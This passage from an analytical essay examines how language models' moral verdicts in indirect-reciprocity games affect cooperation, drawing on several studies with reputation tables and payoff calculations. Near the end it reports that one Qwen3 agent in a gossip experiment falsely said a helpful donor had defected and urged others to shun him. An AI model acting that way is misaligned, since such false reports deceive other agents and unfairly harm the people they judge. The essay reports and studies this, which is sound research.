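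These figures assume that observers always approve of helping a good recipient and never approve of refusing one. Small departures from this assumption can change the figures a great deal. GPT-4o's judgments of how players treat bad recipients are close to simple standing, but it supports little cooperation because it approves 19.7 per cent of refusals to help good recipients. If 90 per cent of recipients are good, a player who never helps anyone earns a good reputation from GPT-4o 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent from Grok 2. A tester should therefore check d_GD even when the moral background concerns only bad recipients.

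### What the motivation instruction does to discriminators

Gemini 1.5 Pro shows how an instruction can change the incentives. Suppose that 90 per cent of recipients are good, everyone agrees on who they are, and nobody makes errors. The chance that each kind of player earns a good reputation follows directly from the measured entries:

| Action rule | Calculation | No instruction | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
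| Always help | 0.9 d_GC + 0.1 d_BC | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| Help only good recipients | 0.9 d_GC + 0.1 d_BD | 0.970 | 0.944 |
| Never help | 0.9 d_GD + 0.1 d_BD | 0.092 | 0.110 |

Discriminators and unconditional helpers treat good recipients alike, so their reputations differ only by 0.1 × (d_BD − d_BC). This difference is +0.008 without an instruction and −0.043 with the motivation sentence. Asking the model to maximise cooperation therefore makes justified defection lower a player's reputation.

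A discriminator also saves the cost of helping bad recipients, so the loss of reputation has to be set against that saving. If a share f of the population are discriminators, a discriminator earns more than an unconditional helper by

0.1 × [c + b × f × (d_BD − d_BC)].

With b = 5, c = 1 and f = 0.9, this gives the last column below.

| Verdicts | d_BD − d_BC | Cooperation index | Discriminator's payoff advantage |
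|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 1 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no instruction | 0.079 | – | 0.14 |
| Simple standing | 0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, motivation | −0.426 | – | −0.09 |
| Image scoring | −1 | 0.51 | −0.35 |

For the three named rules, a larger advantage goes with a higher index. (Shunning breaks the pattern. It gives discriminators the same advantage as simple standing, but so many players lose their good reputations that discriminators end up refusing most people.)

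The instruction turns a small advantage for discriminators into a disadvantage, but cooperation wouldn't necessarily collapse. Under the steered verdicts, discriminators earn less than unconditional helpers only when they make up more than 47 per cent of the population. Defectors earn more than unconditional helpers only when discriminators make up less than about 23 per cent, which leaves a margin of safety between the two thresholds. Under image scoring, both thresholds are 20 per cent, so there is no margin. Pires and colleagues don't report a cooperation index for the steered rules, and calculating one would be the obvious next step.

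Only two of the 21 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, approve more often of refusing a bad recipient than of helping one. With the other 19, a player who discriminates between good and bad recipients loses some reputation even without an added instruction.

### When observers disagree about who is bad

The results so far assume public reputations, meaning that everyone shares one opinion of each player. Pires and colleagues also ran the model with private reputations, where observers form their own opinions and may disagree. Cooperation then almost vanished under most rules, and only rules close to image scoring kept it at a moderate level. Llama 3.3 70B's judgments supported the most cooperation with public reputations but almost none with private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments, which are close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation in both cases.

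The reason is that a refusal looks justified only to an observer who shares the donor's low opinion of the recipient. Suppose each person thinks well of 90 per cent of the others, but forms these opinions independently. A donor and an observer then both consider the recipient good in 81 per cent of cases and bad in 1 per cent, and they disagree in the remaining 18 per cent. This changes how often a discriminator earns a good reputation:

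| Rule | Public reputations | Private reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Simple standing | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Image scoring | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under stern judging, every disagreement between donor and observer about a recipient produces a bad verdict on the donor, who either helps someone the observer considers bad or refuses someone the observer considers good. These verdicts then cause more disagreement. In a population of only discriminators, the share of good opinions falls from 90 per cent to 82, 70, 58 and 51 in successive rounds, by which point reputations are no more informative than chance.

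Under simple standing, the first kind of disagreement does not harm the donor's reputation, but the second does. Discriminators therefore lose the protection they had when reputations were public, while unconditional helpers keep a good reputation with everyone. Image scoring is unaffected because the observer ignores the recipient's reputation.

So the same shift can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. The motivation instruction moved all four models towards image scoring, which is a poor choice for a marketplace with one public rating per seller but may be the best available for a community where people keep their opinions to themselves. A community with gossip falls between these two settings. In the population model, gossip means that players sometimes copy another player's opinion. About 69 such exchanges halve the disagreement in a population of 100. A tester should decide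 which setting the verdicts are for before calling a shift an improvement.

### Would free riders exploit the judgments?

Wei and colleagues apply a different standard, evolutionary stability, and test each action rule against the other 63 possible in the three-player game. The cooperation index covers only three action rules, but it measures how much people help over the long run, including while the population is changing. Image scoring fails the stability test but still supports help in half of all interactions.

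Wei and colleagues claim that free riders could exploit GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments, based on a comparison of those judgments with the motto "one bad, halt". That comparison alone can't establish the claim, because many stable pairs of rules at R = 2 don't follow the motto. Wei and colleagues also cite Suzuki and Akiyama, who found that cooperation can survive under image scoring in three-player games if players contribute only when both co-players are good.

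A simple calculation nevertheless supports their concern. Suppose everyone follows "one bad, halt" in a mostly good population, and a language model approves of withholding in a mixed group with probability y. A player with a bad reputation usually meets two good players, who both withhold. On average, 2 × (1 − y) of them then lose their good reputations, while the original player recovers by contributing. If y is below one half, each bad reputation leads to more than one new bad reputation, so bad reputations spread. At 20 per cent approval, their number multiplies by 1.6 each round. The models approved in only "a minority of cases", which suggests that y is below one half.

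The donation game is safer in this respect because each bad recipient meets one donor at a time, so it can't damage two reputations at once. This is another reason not to apply a conclusion about a shift in one game to the other.

Wei and colleagues could test their claim directly by putting the measured approval rates into their equations. The equations already combine each verdict with the chance of error, so they would also work with a fraction in place of a one or a zero.

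### What the predictions assume

These predictions all depend on people adopting the model's verdicts. Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the model and fully accepts its answer, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how far people follow a model's advice about cooperation. If observers accepted 30 per cent of the verdicts and otherwise judged as before, the fall of 0.256 in Gemini's d_BD would lower the population's d_BD by only 0.077.

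They also assume that everyone uses the same model. Two models can disagree about the same act even when all the facts are public. Llama 3.3 70B approves 82.6 per cent of refusals to help a bad recipient and Gemma 2 27B approves 0.7 per cent, so the two models must disagree on at least 81.9 per cent of these refusals. A community that used both would have something close to private reputations.

However, a single shared model might produce less disagreement than the private version assumes. In the simulation, two observers who hold the same opinion of a recipient can still reach different verdicts by chance whenever an entry is between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, two people who gave the same model the same description should get the same answer. Their verdicts would differ mainly when they described the case differently or had different opinions of the recipient.

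Finally, reputations in both studies are either good or bad. Someone who has helped others for years but is judged bad for refusing to help one cheat has the same reputation as a lifelong free rider. With more than two levels of reputation, a single harsh verdict could do less damage, so the harm from disapproving of justified defection may be smaller outside these models.

### What people think of justified defection

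If people themselves disapprove of justified defection, a model that does the same is at least reflecting common opinion. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity: image scoring or standing strategy?* (2001). Under standing, someone who refuses to help a persistent refuser should receive as much help as before, whereas under image scoring that person should receive less. The participants' donations fitted image scoring better.

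Donations are indirect evidence of moral judgment, since someone might approve of a refusal and still prefer to give to a more generous person. According to the title of the 2020 study mentioned earlier, people treat justified defection as neither justified nor unjustified. Peña and colleagues write that the question of which assessment rule people apply keeps recurring in the experimental literature, so these two results should not be treated as conclusive.

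The two-player prompts make a neutral attitude hard to detect because they allow only "good" or "bad" as answers. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the judges approve or that all are undecided. A tester could give the same cases to people and models, with "neither" as a third answer. This would show whether a model with a d_BD near 0.5, such as Phi-4, resembles people or only appears to.

### Whether a stabilising rule is the right one

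A rule can sustain cooperation and still be morally wrong. Stern judging has the highest index, but it condemns anyone who helps a bad person. In one of the two-player cases, the recipient, Mei, needs money to eat. Few people would think worse of Liam for feeding her, even if she had behaved badly before. A judge who condemned him to deter defectors would be using his reputation as a tool. "One bad, halt" has a similar problem, since the sanction also harms the good co-player.

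Defenders of such rules can answer that the alternative also hurts innocent people. Those who never receive help because defectors have driven out cooperation have a legitimate complaint, even if no single refusal caused this. With b = 5 and c = 1, each act of help produces a net gain of 4, so over 100 interactions an index of 0.96 gives a total gain of 384, compared with 204 for image scoring.

This is a good argument for caring about stability, but it doesn't show that stability determines what is right. Simple standing lets Liam either feed Mei or refuse, and its total is 300. Choosing it over stern judging gives up 84 units of gain so that observers don't have to condemn kindness, and many people would accept that loss. The population model can be used to calculate how much gain each rule gives up, but not to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

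A rule can be stable without having obvious merit. In one system that Peña and colleagues studied, a player with a bad reputation refuses to help anyone, and observers restore the player's good reputation for refusing. They compare it to an honour culture, where people regain respect by retaliating. The system is highly cooperative, and it is stable in every snowdrift game and stag hunt they considered. If stability were enough to make a rule right, observers in those games would be right to praise aggression.

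Someone who asks a model for its opinion of Liam probably expects an assessment of Liam, but the motivation instruction calls for the opinion that will have the best effect on other people. Because the two can differ, a service that used such an instruction should tell its users about it.

### When the judges also act

Language models increasingly act for people as well as advise them, and when they do, one model's verdict can change another model's behaviour. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with nine agents playing the donation game. Every pair met only once, so no agent could repay another directly. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. After each meeting, the recipient could publish a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors could read it.

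Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode helped every time and o4-mini helped 98 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 60 per cent. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models hardly ever helped, even with gossip. Verdicts therefore matter a great deal when agents can see them and expect the game to continue.

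The experiment provides less evidence about justified defection, because Zhu and colleagues report the tone of messages about donors who helped and donors who refused, but don't separate refusals of good recipients from refusals of bad ones. The recipient also judges the donor, so a defector who was just refused help has reason to criticise the donor even if the refusal was justified.

Zhu and colleagues came close to testing this when they added a greedy agent that never helped. The other agents helped it less as they learned about its record. But the greedy agent also left no reviews, so no agent received a bad review for refusing to help it. The agents therefore sanctioned a defector when doing so did not harm their reputations. It is still unknown whether they would sanction one if it did.

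In the theoretical part of their study, Zhu and colleagues argue that gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent refuses to help anyone reported for defecting and recipients truthfully report every refusal. The strategy doesn't excuse refusing a known defector, so a donor who does so also loses their good name. With b = 5, c = 1 and future payoffs discounted by 1 per cent a round, helping the defector costs the donor 1 and preserves a good name worth 4.95 in the next round alone. The donor does better by breaking the strategy, so it doesn't appear to be an equilibrium in that situation, though the proof requires it to be one. Image scoring has the same weakness. Excusing refusals to help known defectors would remove the donor's reason to help them.

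Richer messages could supply that excuse. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a signal of 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then. Unlike a single digit, a written message can include the reason for a refusal, but it can also be false. In one case, a Qwen3 agent received help but reported that the donor had defected and urged others to stop helping him. Zhu and colleagues warn that such systems could unfairly exclude people if used without safeguards.

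Moral background might change how a model judges without changing how it plays, or the reverse. Going by the results of Peña and colleagues, such a mismatch would make cooperation less stable. For example, a model that refuses to help recipients with bad reputations but condemns others for doing the same would undermine players who behave as it does.

A tester could check for this by adding the motivation instruction to the agents' prompts, letting a third agent write the messages, and recording how often donors refuse bad recipients and how often the messages condemn those refusals. A second version with a permission to sanction would show whether the permission changes both rates. If the agents refused defectors more often but the messages still condemned the refusals, the permission would be damaging the reputations of the agents that acted on it.
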